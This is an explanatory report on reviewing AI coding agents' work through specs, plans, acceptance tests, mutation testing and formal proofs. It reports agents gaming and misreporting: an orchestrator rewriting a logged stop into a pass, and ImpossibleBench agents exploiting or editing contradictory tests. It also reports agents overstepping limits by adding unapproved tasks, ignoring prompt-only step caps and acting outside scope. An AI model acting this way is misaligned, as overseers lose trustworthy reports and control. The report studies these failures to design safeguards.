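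The lower figure makes the agent look worse than it is. Each task had nearly ten checked items on average, so an agent that met 90% of them, with its misses spread at random, would complete only a little over a third of tasks without a miss. A missing line in a report counted as much as a broken interface. If two conditions conflicted and the agent correctly gave up the less important one, the task still failed. Anthropic has also released stronger models since. Even so, Claude Opus 4.8 solved 43.6% of the tasks, so on at least 24.6% of all tasks the code worked although the agent had missed at least one condition.

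On average across seven models, agents obeyed 66.6% of the limits on what to change but only 41.0% of the instructions on what to report. The low reporting figure is a problem for upstream review, because a reviewer who doesn't read the code depends heavily on the agent's report.

### Do agents follow their own plans?

Agents often stray even from plans they wrote themselves. In *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?*, Oota, Herrera and colleagues (2026) had three openly available models plan fixes for real GitHub bugs and then carry them out with the plan in the prompt. Depending on the model, the agent completed every step in the planned order in 12% to 25% of runs, even with other actions allowed between steps. The range was 13% to 26% for plans of four or five steps, which includes the length of the five-step reset plan, and 4% to 16% for plans of six or seven.

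These percentages are rough. A program judged whether each action matched a step, and it agreed poorly with two human judges on a sample of household tasks. The two people agreed with each other about as poorly, which suggests that it is often unclear whether an agent has carried out a step. The three models are also weaker than the ones many developers use.

The researchers then built the plan into the program that runs the agent, so that the program decided which part came next. The strongest of the three models fixed 44% of the bugs this way, compared with 36% when the plan was only in the prompt and 38% with no plan. The 44% comes from the best of four such designs, so it somewhat overstates the method's benefit. On the household tasks, a language model's rating of a plan had almost no relation to whether the agent succeeded, so a good plan may be weak evidence that the agent did the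 work well.

Liu and colleagues call the plan in an agent's prompt "only advisory". They suspect it loses influence as the conversation fills with file contents and error messages. Repeating the plan every five steps, which a team could easily do, raised the success rate of all four models they tested.

Departing from a plan is sometimes right. In the same experiments, some models wrote a faulty test because the plan told them to reproduce the bug first, and then got stuck trying to make it pass. Without a plan, the same models skipped that test and fixed the bug. If an agent discovers that `redeem()` is the wrong place for the time check, it should put the check elsewhere and tell the owner. However, agents did worst at reporting in Zhu and colleagues' tasks.

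Revising a requirement can also cause failures. If the owner asks for 60 minutes and later changes it to 30, the conversation contains both numbers. *SpecPath* (2026) gave agents the same final requirements either directly or through a series of changes. The agents met those requirements in 78.8% of runs when given them directly, and in 78.7% on average otherwise. But some agents that succeeded when given the requirements directly failed after a particular series of changes. Starting a new conversation with only the approved text would remove the old wording, though by these figures it wouldn't raise the average success rate.

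### A workflow with six stages

Abdo and Brom (2026), in *A Gated Spec-Driven Workflow*, studied the logs of a workflow they had designed for Claude Code. The workflow has six stages: a record of product decisions, a spec, a plan, a task list, execution and archiving. A person must approve each document before the next stage begins, and a reviewer agent checks it against a list of typical faults.

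During execution, an orchestrator agent gives each task to a fresh executor agent, with a list of the files it may change. After each block of tasks, the orchestrator compares the project folder with an inventory from the start of the round. It is supposed to stop if it finds a change that wasn't declared in any task. Almost all of these controls are instructions that the same model has to carry out.

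The logs cover nine features in seven projects, five of which produced books, research notes or a paper instead of software. The agents completed 288 of the 581 planned tasks. The only undeclared change the executors left in the project folders was some cache files from a syntax check, which the orchestrator caught. In all, the orchestrator flagged undeclared changes in 11 of 247 checks but stopped work in only four cases.

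| Main source of the undeclared change | Checks flagged | Work stopped |
|---|---|---|
| A program that syncs files to the cloud | 6 | 3 |
| The orchestrator, usually at the authors' request | 3 | 0 |
| A command that verified a task | 1 | 0 |
| An executor | 1 | 1 |

Eleven is a minimum, because the orchestrator recorded some other undeclared changes as clean. It was generally less reliable than the executors. In one project it logged a stop and, seconds later, ran a script to change the verdict to a pass. The script edited the wrong row, so the stop stayed in the log, but the work continued.

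In the same project, the orchestrator asked whether to replace some figures in a book and took a vague reply as consent. It added four tasks to the list a person had approved. The reviewer agent objected that nobody had approved the new tasks, but within two minutes the orchestrator had edited them and sent them out. The authors later ordered it to undo the replacement.

The reviewer agent seems to have been more useful. On first review, it reported a blocking fault, one that must be fixed before work continues, in 15 of 20 documents, including all four specs and all four task lists. Common faults were technical claims without evidence, subjective acceptance criteria, and checks that nobody could run as written. But nobody confirmed that the faults were real. The reviewer may object too readily, since it found nothing wrong in only five of 111 reports, although it had been instructed to expect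 no faults most of the time.

Abdo and Brom ran their own projects and had no control condition, so they can't tell whether the executors stayed within bounds because of the file lists or would have done so anyway. Claude Code also wrote the logs and did the analysis under their direction. The study is better evidence of how such controls fail than of how well they work.

### Asking an agent and stopping it

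In *Introducing Consort*, Hartman (2026) argues that a rule the agent can ignore isn't really a control. He distinguishes three approaches. A team can write rules in the prompt and hope the agent obeys them. It can put its effort into a strong spec and plan and mostly trust the agent to build from them, which is how he describes Spec Kit. Or it can run the agent inside controls the agent can't change. The table shows how the last approach differs from a plain request for the reset link.

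| Control | As a request | Enforced | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| File list | "Change only the reset code" | A program refuses to write to any other file | The agent sets 60 minutes in a permitted file |
| Locked tests | "Don't edit the acceptance tests" | The agent can run the tests but has no permission to change them | No test covers two simultaneous requests |
| Traceability | "Test every requirement" | The build fails if a requirement has no test linked to it | The linked test checks too little |

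Locked tests matter because agents sometimes get past failing tests by disabling or deleting them. For traceability, each requirement gets a number, each test names the number it covers, and a script looks for numbers without a test. If the owner's second line, "The link works once", had been left without a test, the script would have flagged it, but it can't check whether a test for that line is any good.

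There is some evidence that permission checks help keep agents within the approved scope. In Qu and colleagues' larger set of tasks, Sonnet 4.6 acted outside the scope in 27.7% of runs in Claude Code, which ran without permission checks, and in 1.1% of runs in OpenHands, which asks before continuing. The two products differ in other ways, so the checks may not explain the whole gap. Asking also works only if the person considers the question, and many developers approve such requests without looking closely.

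*Designing Collaborative AI-Driven Workflows for Scientific Software Engineering* (Dhruv, Knobbe and colleagues, 2026) describes using agents to translate a large physics program from Fortran to C++. People wrote the spec and the plan and recorded the approvals. The agents could read these files but were supposed to write only to their own log. In some runs, program code capped the number of steps and tool calls. In others, the limits were only in the prompt, and the agents exceeded them. According to Abdo and Brom, one continued for 67 rounds when its limit was 30. A pair of agents with enforced limits, one writing and one reviewing, translated about as many files as a larger team at about a third of the cost per file.

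None of this shows that enforcement produces better software. Hartman expects it to, but presents this as a hypothesis for a future experiment. Few teams seem to enforce much. Abdo and Brom cite a search of 10,008 repositories in which fewer than 1% of agent configuration files set any permission boundaries.

Strict limits also block legitimate work. In *Claim Plane* (2026), an agent declares in advance what it will or might need to change, and a program blocks everything else. An agent working on the reset link might also have to fix the code that sends the email. A person or a further rule must then determine whether this is a reasonable extension or the start of a redesign. Abdo and Brom had a similar problem with changes they requested themselves, because their workflow had no proper way to accept them in the middle of a round. A team that enforces scope should therefore expect to answer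 questions during the work as well as before it. Even with scope enforced, what runs can differ from what a person approved.

### When the spec goes out of date

Code that matches its spec on the day of the merge may not match it a year later. According to *The Spec Growth Engine* (2026), this usually happens because developers update the code, put off updating the spec, and never return to it. The tests don't reveal the problem, because they can all pass while the spec describes different behavior.

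Specs full of implementation detail are especially likely to go out of date, according to Agarwal and colleagues. A sentence naming `redeem()` becomes false as soon as someone renames the function, while "the link expires after 30 minutes" can stay true even if all the code is rewritten. The practitioners they interviewed mostly described comparing the spec with the code when they finished a change, not periodically afterward.

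Outdated documents do more damage when agents read them. Abdo and Brom cite an experiment of 320 runs with Claude Code and Codex in which the instruction file no longer matched the code. When nothing corrected the agents, they followed the outdated file in 90.1% of their choices.

A regular check can find conflicts between the spec and the code but can't resolve them. Suppose it finds a limit of 30 minutes in the reset spec and 15 in the code. An agent may have departed from the spec, or the team may have shortened the limit after a security complaint and forgotten to update the spec. The mismatch looks the same in both cases. Someone has to know which limit the owner wants now, and neither file contains that. The change history may help if somebody explained the 15-minute limit when it was set, although an agent may have written that explanation too.

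A team can decide in advance which document to follow when they conflict. Dhruv and colleagues tell their agents that the spec takes precedence. This is sensible for a translation, where experts maintain the spec and the right answers come from the old program. The same rule could do harm on a live website, where an agent that ran Spec Kit's comparison against the outdated spec could set the limit back to 30 minutes and undo the security fix.

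## What makes an acceptance test fit to stand in for reading the code?

A team that doesn't read the code needs something better than the agent's own report to check whether the agent built what a person approved. Teams usually use acceptance tests for this. The tests' value depends on how well people judge them and how many faults they would catch.

### Are tests easier to judge than code?

The study behind TiCoder, the tool that asks a person whether a proposed result is right, comes closest to answering this question. In *LLM-based Test-driven Interactive Code Generation* (Fakhoury, Naik and colleagues, 2024), 15 programmers each worked on three short problems. Each problem came with five versions of a program, four of them faulty, and participants had 15 minutes to find the correct one. They used a different assistant for each problem. One displayed all five versions. Another first showed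 two tests, asked whether each should pass, and removed the versions that were inconsistent with the answers. The third showed only the input of each test and asked the participant to supply the result.

| | Code only | Judging a proposed result | Supplying the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 40% | 84% | 64% |
| Average time | 5 min 28 s | 4 min 44 s | 4 min 14 s |
| Reported mental load (0–100) | 45 | 28 | 30 |

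Both kinds of test significantly reduced mental load, but only judging a proposed result significantly improved accuracy. The differences in time could be due to chance.

People made more mistakes when they had to supply the result themselves. One problem was to find the smallest number missing from a list, counting from zero. For the list 1, 2, 4, 6 the answer is 0, and everyone who saw 0 as the proposed result accepted it. When participants had to fill in the number, half wrote 3. The researchers suspect that some people would also have accepted 3 if the tool had proposed it. Such a mistake makes the tool throw out every correct version, so the researchers recommend letting people skip a test they are unsure about.

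The sample was only 15 people, and nine of them came from universities, although Lahiri describes the participants as professional developers. A bigger limitation for upstream review is that no group approved the tests without seeing the code. The experiment shows that tests help people judge code when they also read it. The tests left participants only three or four versions to read, which alone makes the right one easier to find.

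TiCoder also chooses the tests that split the versions of the code most evenly. It runs each candidate test on all the versions, counts how many pass and how many fail, and divides the smaller number by the larger. Suppose an agent has written ten versions of the reset code. A test that five versions pass and five fail scores 5/5, or 1, and either answer from the owner removes half the versions. A test that only one version fails scores 1/9. In a simulation where the correct program supplied the user's answers, a single answer raised GPT-4's success rate on one set of problems from 67% to 82%. An owner with time to approve only a few tests should therefore see the ones that some plausible versions pass and others fail.

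Spadini, Palomba and colleagues studied a milder use of tests in *Test-Driven Code Review* (2019), where reviewers read the changed tests before the changed code. In an experiment with 93 developers and more than 150 reviews, those who read the tests first found the same proportion of faults in the code as other reviewers and more of the faults in the tests. They noticed fewer maintainability problems in the code. That is a good trade for a team that relies on its tests, but these developers still read the code afterwards.

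*Test Code Review in the Era of GitHub Actions* (2026) replicates a different study by Spadini, from 2018. The 2018 study found that test files were no less prone to defects than other code, and that time pressure and managers' incentives discouraged people from reviewing them thoroughly. Tests therefore need at least as much scrutiny as the code they check, but have often received less.

### Keeping the tests out of the agent's reach

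Someone other than the code's author should write the test, such as the owner, a colleague or an agent in a fresh conversation that has read only the spec. Konstantinou and colleagues found that models write weaker tests when they have just seen the faulty code.

The agent also shouldn't be able to change the tests. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) measured how often agents pass tests by exploiting them. It altered the tests in existing programming tasks to contradict the task descriptions. For the reset link, an equivalent change would be to keep the 30-minute rule in the spec and add a test that requires the site to accept a link at minute 31. The agents' instructions were to follow the description and to stop if a test was wrong. An agent that obeyed would fail, so every pass meant that the agent had put the test ahead of the description.

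GPT-5 passed 76% of the altered bug-fixing tasks from real projects, but only 2.9% of the altered tasks that were small, self-contained problems. In another version of the bug-fixing tasks, two tests contradicted each other. GPT-5 passed 54% of these and Claude Opus 4.1 passed 50%. The table shows how several measures affected the agents on bug-fixing tasks.

| Measure | Effect on exploitation | Drawback |
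|---|---|---|
| Stricter instructions | GPT-5 fell from 66% to 54%, Claude Opus 4.1 from 55% to 50% | Half the tasks still passed |
| A way to stop and call a person | GPT-5 fell from 54% to 9%, o3 from 49% to 12% | Much less effect on Claude Opus 4.1 |
| Tests the agent can read but not change | Large fall for Claude Opus 4.1 | Other ways of exploiting tests remain |
| Hidden tests | Close to zero | Agents solved fewer ordinary tasks |

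All the models date from 2025 or earlier and could not pass the altered tasks honestly, so the rates are a poor guide to how often today's agents exploit sound tests. They are better evidence that the measures help, and a team could adopt most of these in an afternoon. Letting the agent call a person seems especially worthwhile, because the owner needs to know anyway when a test contradicts the spec.

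Asking another model to look for exploitation is less reliable. Monitors caught 86–89% of cases in small problems but only 42–65% in bug-fixing tasks, which are closer to the work teams give agents.

A hidden test is one that the agent writing the code cannot see or edit. Hiding every test deprives the agent of useful feedback, so a sensible compromise is to show it some tests and hide others, as StrongDM does with its scenarios. The agent building the reset link might see the test at minute 31 but not one at minute 45. If its code refuses the link at 31 but accepts it at 45, the code was probably fitted to the visible test.

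Hidden tests can lose their value if the agent is told which ones failed after each attempt, because it can gradually work out what they check. Zhong and colleagues found a related effect with visible tests. Allowing several attempts with feedback raised the average success rate on ordinary tasks from 80% to 83% but also raised exploitation from 33% to 38%. A team could run its hidden tests only at the end and write new ones after revealing a failure to the agent.

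### When the test is wrong and the code is right

Hidden tests can also fail correct code, because the agent has no way to discover a requirement that the spec leaves out. SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real bug reports with hidden tests, used to be a standard measure of coding agents. OpenAI had created this version to remove impossible tasks. In February 2026, OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* reported an audit of tasks that models often failed to solve, which made up 27.6% of the set. At least 59.4% of the audited tasks had tests that rejected working code.

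That makes about 82 of the 138 audited tasks, or at least 16% of the whole set. Whale Alert's *OpenAI audit says popular SWE-bench Verified benchmark is ‘contaminated’ by broken tests* (2026) gives the main causes. In 35.5% of the audited tasks, the tests relied on particular function names that the description didn't mention, and in another 18.8% they checked for unrelated features. OpenAI chose tasks that models kept failing, so an ordinary set of tests should have far fewer such faults. But people had already screened these tasks, which suggests that such faults are easy to miss.

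Acceptance tests should check only what the spec requires. If a hidden test for the reset link calls `redeem()` directly, an agent that builds a working page but names its function `use_link()` would fail. A test that fills in the form on the website would work with either name, and the owner would find it easier to understand.

A wrongly rejected change does less harm than a wrongly accepted one, since nothing reaches users. It is still especially annoying for a team that has stopped reading code, because someone has to work out whether the test or the code is at fault. Monperrus's comparison of two independent versions can also reveal tests that would reject correct code in advance. If one version passes a test and the other fails, either the failing version has a fault or the test requires something the spec doesn't.

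### Measuring a suite by breaking the code

Even when every test is correct, the suite as a whole may check very little. Mutation testing measures this. A program makes a small change to the code, such as replacing 30 minutes with 60, and runs the tests. If a test fails, the suite has caught the change. If they all pass, the change survives. The mutation score is the share caught:

**mutation score = changes caught ÷ changes that alter what the program does**

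Two test suites for the reset link both check that a link works at minute 5 and sets the new password, and that a second use at minute 10 fails. To check expiry, one suite tries an unused link after two hours and the other tries it at minute 31. Here are ten changes to the code from the diff.

| Change to the code | Suite with two-hour test | Suite with minute-31 test |
|---|---|---|
| 30 minutes becomes 60 | survives | caught |
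| 30 minutes becomes 20 | survives | survives |
| "More than 30" becomes "less than 30" | caught | caught |
| "More than 30" becomes "30 or more" | survives | survives |
| Remove the time check | caught | caught |
| Remove the check for a used link | caught | caught |
| Don't fill in `used_at` | caught | caught |
| Don't save the link after use | caught | caught |
| Don't save the new password | caught | caught |
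| Remove the check for a link that doesn't exist | survives | survives |
| **Mutation score** | **6/10 = 60%** | **7/10 = 70%** |

The two-hour test looks reasonable, and an owner would probably approve it. But it also passes with a 60-minute limit, because a two-hour-old link has expired under either limit. Moving the test to minute 31 catches the mistake with no extra effort.

The three remaining changes show which tests to add. Testing that a link still works at minute 29 would catch the 20-minute limit, and testing a made-up link would catch the missing check. The third change differs from the original only at exactly 30 minutes, and the spec doesn't say whether a link still works then, so someone has to decide before writing the test. Surviving changes are useful even to an owner who can't read code, because someone can put them to her as plain questions, such as whether she would mind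 if links stopped working after 20 minutes.

With those three tests the suite scores 100%, but it could still be wrong. The program only changes existing code, so the score can't reveal a missing test for something the agent never wrote, such as cancelling an old link when the user asks for a new one. A high score means that the tests detect changes in the code's present behaviour, but a person still has to decide whether that behaviour is what she wanted.

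### From examples to properties

An example test covers one moment, such as 12:31. A property-based test states a rule and has a computer try it on many generated cases. Kiro can derive such tests from its requirements, and the EARS pattern suits this because each sentence already names an event and a result. The rule about expiry might become:

```python
@given(minutes=integers(min_value=0, max_value=120))
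def test_expiry(minutes):
    link = send_link(at=noon)
    accepted = try_link(link, at=noon + timedelta(minutes=minutes))
    assert accepted == (minutes <= 30)
```

The first line makes the tool choose whole numbers of minutes from 0 to 120. The last line requires the site to accept the link up to minute 30 and refuse it afterwards. This short test replaces the separate tests at minutes 5, 29, 30 and 31, provided the tool happens to try the right numbers.

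The range of numbers the tool picks from affects how likely the test is to catch a mistake. If the code wrongly allows 60 minutes, the test fails only when the tool picks a number from 31 to 60. If the tool picks evenly from 0 to 120, each try has about a 25% chance of catching the mistake, and 100 tries are practically certain to catch it. If the range runs to 10,000 minutes, the chance on each try is only 0.3%, and 100 tries miss the mistake about three times in four. Good tools improve the odds by favouring small and extreme values, but whoever approves the test should still check the range.

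Properties can also cover sequences of events. A tool could generate random series of requests, link openings and password changes, and check after each that no link has set more than one password. It might find a combination that nobody thought to write down. When a case fails, many tools search for a simpler case that also fails. The owner might then see "the site accepted a link at minute 31", which she can judge as easily as a TiCoder question.

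The property can still be wrong. If the agent derives "after anyone opens a link, the site refuses it" from the owner's words, the tool will pass the broken page in hundreds of cases. The owner should approve a plain-English version of the property, and a programmer should check that the test code matches it.

### Approving a statement and having a machine check the proof

A formal proof covers every case, not just the many that a property-based test tries. In formal verification, someone writes a precise mathematical statement about a program and proves it. A small program called a proof checker then confirms every step. This is the strongest form of upstream review because a person has to read only the statement.

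In *Prediction*, Kleppmann (2025) would rather have an AI prove its code correct than have people review the code. He argues that it doesn't matter if the model writes a nonsensical proof, because the checker rejects it and the model has to try again. The checker is small and itself verified, so a false proof has almost no chance of getting through. The hard part becomes choosing the right statement to prove.

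For years the main obstacle to formal verification was the effort it took. *The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026) gives the example of seL4, the core of an operating system, which has about 8,700 lines of code and took years of expert work to verify. In October 2026, Anthropic and the verification company Theorem showed how much less effort is now needed. According to Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026), Claude proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries.

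The libraries came from OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that feeds programs huge numbers of generated inputs to try to crash them. Claude and its supervisors turned those existing tests into formal statements, which is much like turning a property-based test into a proof. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports that the proofs cover 239 test programs and show that each exits normally on any input under 64 megabytes, without a crash, a memory error or a failed internal check. The work took a few weeks.

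*Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (Smith, 2026) describes proofs that nobody will ever read in full. Nobody has to, because the core of Rocq, a proof tool, checked them. People do need to examine the statement that was proved and the assumptions behind it. The proofs assume a particular kind of processor, a simplified description of Linux, a fixed amount of memory and a program that does one thing at a time. Anthropic has published some of these trusted parts and invited others to check them.

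The guarantee is also narrower than "no bugs". A reset page that accepts every link, however old, has a bug but never crashes. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) makes the same point about logic bugs, which break unwritten rules about how software should work and rarely cause the failures that automatic tools detect. OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), a Russian news report, mentions a stronger proof by Claude, that compression code in the Linux kernel follows its published standard. Most business software has no published standard, so its owner has to write the statement to be proved.

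For the reset link, that statement might be:

**the site accepts link L at time t ⟺ L is unused at t, and 0 ≤ t − sent(L) ≤ 30 minutes**

The double arrow means "exactly when". With a single arrow from left to right, the statement would require only that every accepted link be unused and recent. A site that refuses every link would satisfy that, because it never accepts one. The owner may well overlook the difference, and the proof checker would not flag either version.

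### A valid proof of the wrong thing

Language models make such mistakes when they write the statements themselves. Tolmach and Klaus, whose company sells verification services, describe an example from another team's benchmark. A model had to translate a deliberately false claim, that if 3^x = 5 then 3^(x+2) = 51. The correct result is 9 × 5 = 45. The model made x a whole number, but no whole number satisfies 3^x = 5. Anything follows from an impossible condition, so the false claim became provable.

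A statement about the reset link could be empty in the same way. "The site refuses every link that someone used before the site created it" is true of any program, since no such link exists. In one result that Tolmach and Klaus cite, an agent's graduate-level mathematical statements passed the proof tool's basic checks 89.5% of the time but matched the original meaning only 60.5% of the time. In another study, models acting as judges missed a quarter of the faulty specifications.

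A proof may also be about a different program from the one that runs. When a model writes a simplified description of the code to reason about, it can leave out an error or a callback. One team asked Claude to describe how the database Etcd keeps several computers in agreement, and Claude essentially reproduced the description in a well-known paper. That description passed every check but had little to do with Etcd. Anthropic and Theorem avoided this problem by proving properties of the compiled program itself. In *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification*, Leip (2026) took the same approach for programs that run on the processors in most PCs and servers, which also removes the need to trust the compiler.

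In an older study, *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (2017), Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues spent more than eight months looking for bugs in three research systems that experts had built by hand, and found 16. Each system keeps several computers in agreement and came with a machine-checked proof.

| Where the bugs were | Number | Example |
|---|---|---|
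| The connection to the network, disk and memory | 11 | A server deleted its old backup before safely writing the new one |
| The specification | 2 | A check could never fail, because it repeated a condition the program had just tested |
| The verification tools | 3 | A build tool reported success when the program searching for proofs had crashed |
| The agreement methods that the proofs covered | 0 | |

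The last row is impressive because these methods are notoriously hard to program. A sample of one year's bug reports from four widely used systems without proofs included 12 bugs in the corresponding parts. The comparison is rough, since those systems were much larger and had many more users. Still, a fault in a proven part goes undetected only if the specification or the tools contain a matching fault, which is much less likely than a single mistake.

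Nearly all the bugs came from false assumptions about the software's surroundings. One server crashed when the network delivered only part of a request, because its code relied on requests always arriving in one piece. A proof about the reset link would probably assume that the database handles one request at a time. If the database doesn't, two simultaneous requests can both use the link, even though the proof is valid. Fonseca and colleagues recommend ordinary tests for these assumptions, and their tests detected 13 of the 16 bugs.

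The researchers also applied the idea behind mutation testing to the specification of IronFleet, a system with code to stop it from carrying out a repeated request twice. They disabled that code by changing seven lines, and the altered program still passed verification because the specification didn't require the protection. IronFleet's developers replied that they knew this and didn't regard it as a bug, but an application that relied on the protection would still have been harmed.

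They then wrote a program that makes such changes automatically. It needed an average of 18 attempts in one function and about 8,000 in another to find a change that disabled the protection and still passed, so a developer has to point the program at the parts that matter. For the reset link, the team can make a single informative change by replacing 30 minutes with 60 in the code and running the proof again. If the proof still succeeds, the approved statement doesn't enforce the 30-minute limit.

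## Which defects remain in code that passes its approved tests?

Suppose the finished reset link passes every acceptance test the owner approved, including the ones at minutes 29 and 31. The code could still have any of the faults below, even if the agent never tried to cheat the tests.

| Class | Fault in the reset link | Why the tests pass |
|---|---|---|
| Security | The secret code in the link is a six-digit number | The tests behave like honest users, who don't guess codes |
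| Performance | The site finds a link by reading the whole table | The test database holds only a few links |
| Timing | Two simultaneous requests can both use one link | The tests send one request at a time |
| Structure | The agent wrote a second copy of the code that sends email | Both copies work, and the tests check only behaviour |
| Extra behaviour | The site logs the user in after the reset | Nobody asked for this, so no test forbids it |

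A six-digit code has a million possible values. An attacker who requests a reset for someone else's account has 30 minutes to guess the code. At 100 guesses a second, the attacker can make 180,000 guesses, which gives an 18% chance of taking over the account.

The slow lookup takes no noticeable time with ten links in the table. With five million, the site reads 2.5 million rows on average to find one link. An index (a sorted list of the codes) would cut that to about 23 steps. The second copy of the mail code is harmless until someone changes the sender's address in one copy and forgets the other. If the site normally also asks for a code from the user's phone, logging her in lets anyone who can read her email skip that step.

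### Working code that isn't secure

The best evidence concerns security, because researchers can test for it by attacking the program. In *Is Vibe Coding Safe?*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2025) collected 186 features of open-source projects that people had written with a security hole and later repaired. They deleted each feature, had agents rewrite it from a description of what it should do, and ran separate tests for function and security. SWE-agent running Claude 4 Sonnet produced the most working code. It got 57.0% of the features to work, but only 11.8% to be both working and secure, although its instructions included a brief general reminder about security.

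One of the features was the password check in Django, a toolkit for building websites. The secure version takes about the same time whether or not an account has a usable password. The agent's version returned immediately when there was no usable password, so an attacker could time the replies and work out which usernames existed. The functional tests passed because the check still returned the correct result every time.

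Newer models write working code far more often, but most of that code is still insecure. In *Last Secure Code Benchmark*, Wu, Ge and colleagues (2026) gave six models 450 tasks based on 150 real vulnerabilities. Each task's specification described the functions in detail but never mentioned security, much like a spec that an owner might approve. Depending on the model, 73.6% to 91.3% of the results worked. Claude Fable 5, the best model for security, produced code that both worked and was secure on 25.1% of the tasks.

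In one task, agents had to write code that imports an archive of files. Kimi K3 wrote 207 lines, tested them with 33 checks of its own, and passed all 14 hidden functional tests. It failed all four security tests because it read the uploaded files with a parser that creates whatever program objects a file names, which an attacker can exploit. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol used the parser's safe setting, a one-line difference that a reader who knew the parser could have spotted.

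These rates don't apply to ordinary code, because the researchers chose places where someone had already made a security mistake. Some models also reproduced the original code from memory, including the security flaw, which they couldn't do with a new feature. But the reset link is the kind of feature where such mistakes happen, so the results should worry its owner.

The gap between working code and secure code is shrinking slowly. *Newer and Bigger, but Safer?* (Santos de Moura, Matuschek and colleagues, 2026) tested 32 models from seven families on short programming tasks. In every family, the newest version wrote more code that was both working and secure than the oldest did, but no family closed the gap. Some of the newest models also made mistakes that their predecessors had avoided. The researchers therefore advise developers to repeat their security checks whenever they change models.

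### Asking for security

The owner could ask for secure code. Wu, Ge and colleagues repeated their experiment on four models with an extra sentence asking for an implementation "free of any plausible vulnerabilities". The table shows the share of tasks on which the code both worked and was secure.

| | Without the sentence | With the sentence |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 24.7% | 46.2% |
| GLM-5.3 | 21.3% | 38.2% |
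| Qwen3.8-Max | 22.0% | 37.6% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 18.0% | 19.1% |

That is a large gain for three of the models, and the share of working code hardly changed. A team could add the sentence to its standing rules once and leave it there. But most of the code was still insecure. Even when Zhao and colleagues told their older model exactly which type of weakness to avoid, the share of secure features rose only from 11.8% to 15.1%.

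The reminder helped least where security depends on a policy. Without it, the six models together produced working and secure code in 34.3% of attempts when the danger was a memory error, which careful programmers avoid by habit. They did so in 2.4% of attempts when the program had to refuse to contact certain addresses, and in 0.7% when it had to withhold certain information. Both rates were still among the lowest with the reminder.

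Upstream review could help a lot with these policies, because an owner who can't read code can still state them. For example, the reset page might show "no account has this address" when a visitor enters an unknown email, which would let anyone check whether a particular person uses the site. The owner can add a fourth line to her spec: "The page shows the same message whether or not the address has an account." This would be easy to test. Wu, Ge and colleagues didn't test specs with such lines, so we don't know how often agents would follow them.

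Sometimes the codebase already contains the safeguard that new code needs, and the agent only has to use it. In *A.S.E 2.0* (2026), agents came across the relevant safeguard in only 27–36% of runs, because most of their searches were for code related to the function they were building. Their code was more often secure when they had seen the safeguard. A plan reviewer who knows the codebase can add a line naming the safeguard.

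Automatic scanners do not fully replace a person reading the code. Laycock would leave known security problems to tools, but in *A.S.E 2.0* a scanner failed to flag 40% of the programs that a real attack broke. It also flagged 27% of those that withstood the attack, though some of these may have had other vulnerabilities. Tests that attack the running program are better evidence, but they cover only the attacks someone has thought of.

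A second model might cover attacks that the first one missed. On 44.0% of the tasks in Wu, Ge and colleagues' experiment, at least one of the six models succeeded, while the best single model succeeded on 25.1%. All six failed on the other 56%. A team wouldn't get the whole benefit, because it would have to know which of the six programs was secure.

### Slow code and simultaneous requests

There is much less research on performance and timing faults in agents' code. When security experts examined a sample of Qwen3.8-Max's failures in the same experiment, they found many programs that froze because two parts waited for each other, or slowed down sharply as their input grew. They didn't count how many of these faults the functional tests missed.

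Such a defect caused a well-known outage before coding agents existed. In July 2019, Cloudflare, a company that protects websites from attacks, released a firewall rule with a badly designed search pattern that needed an enormous number of steps on some inputs. Processors across Cloudflare's network ran at full load, and many of its customers' websites were unavailable for about half an hour. The rule had passed the company's tests, which could not detect excessive processor use. Cloudflare then planned to measure the speed of every rule as part of its tests.

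The reset link's owner can do the same before the code exists by adding "With five million links stored, the site answers within half a second" to the spec. Testing this requires a database filled with five million links, which an agent can create in minutes. Predicting how big the table will get is harder. If the owner guesses 10,000 links, the slow version will probably pass the test.

Timing faults are harder to test for. A test can send two requests at once, but the fault appears only if they arrive within a brief interval, so the test might pass a hundred times and fail the next time. It is more reliable to correct the plan, which checks `used_at` and fills it in as separate steps. A better plan would use a single database command for both:

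```sql
UPDATE reset_links SET used_at = now()
WHERE id = :id AND used_at IS NULL
```

If two requests run this command at the same time, the database lets only one change the row, and the site refuses the other. The owner could approve the rule that a link never sets more than one password, even when two requests arrive together, but only a programmer can tell whether the plan enforces it.

### Would a maintainer accept the code?

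METR's *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) tested whether the maintainers of open-source projects would accept code that passes hidden tests. Maintainers decide which changes to merge and have to look after the code afterwards. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, had four maintainers from three projects review 296 changes written by agents. Most of these had passed the tests in SWE-bench Verified, the set of real bug reports that OpenAI later stopped using. The maintainers didn't know whether a person or an agent had written each change.

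The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written changes that the projects had already merged, and accepted only 68% of them. METR therefore measured the agents against that 68%, so a model whose changes the maintainers accepted 34% of the time would score 50%. Even after this adjustment, the maintainers would have rejected about half of the agents' changes that had passed the tests.

Maintainers rejected some changes for poor quality, such as wordy code or code that ignored the project's conventions. They rejected others because the code didn't properly fix the problem or broke something else, faults that the hidden tests had missed.

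A team would probably get better results today, because the newest model tested was Claude Sonnet 4.5 and the agents had one attempt, with no chance to respond to comments. However, METR told the maintainers to ignore missing tests, which made the agents' changes easier to accept. In METR's earlier *Research Update* (2025), none of the 15 Claude 3.7 Sonnet changes that METR examined was fit to merge as it stood. METR estimated that a person would need an average of 42 minutes to repair each one.

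Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin, built the FrontierCode benchmark to measure automatically whether a maintainer would merge an agent's change (Lu, Pan and colleagues, *Introducing FrontierCode*, 2026). According to Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1*, the grading combines hidden tests with criteria that maintainers wrote for correct behaviour, safety for existing functions, style and the project's conventions. In November 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 scored 49.1% on version 2.0, the best result in Anthropic's comparison. Cognition picks hard problems, so this doesn't mean that maintainers would reject half of an agent's everyday changes.

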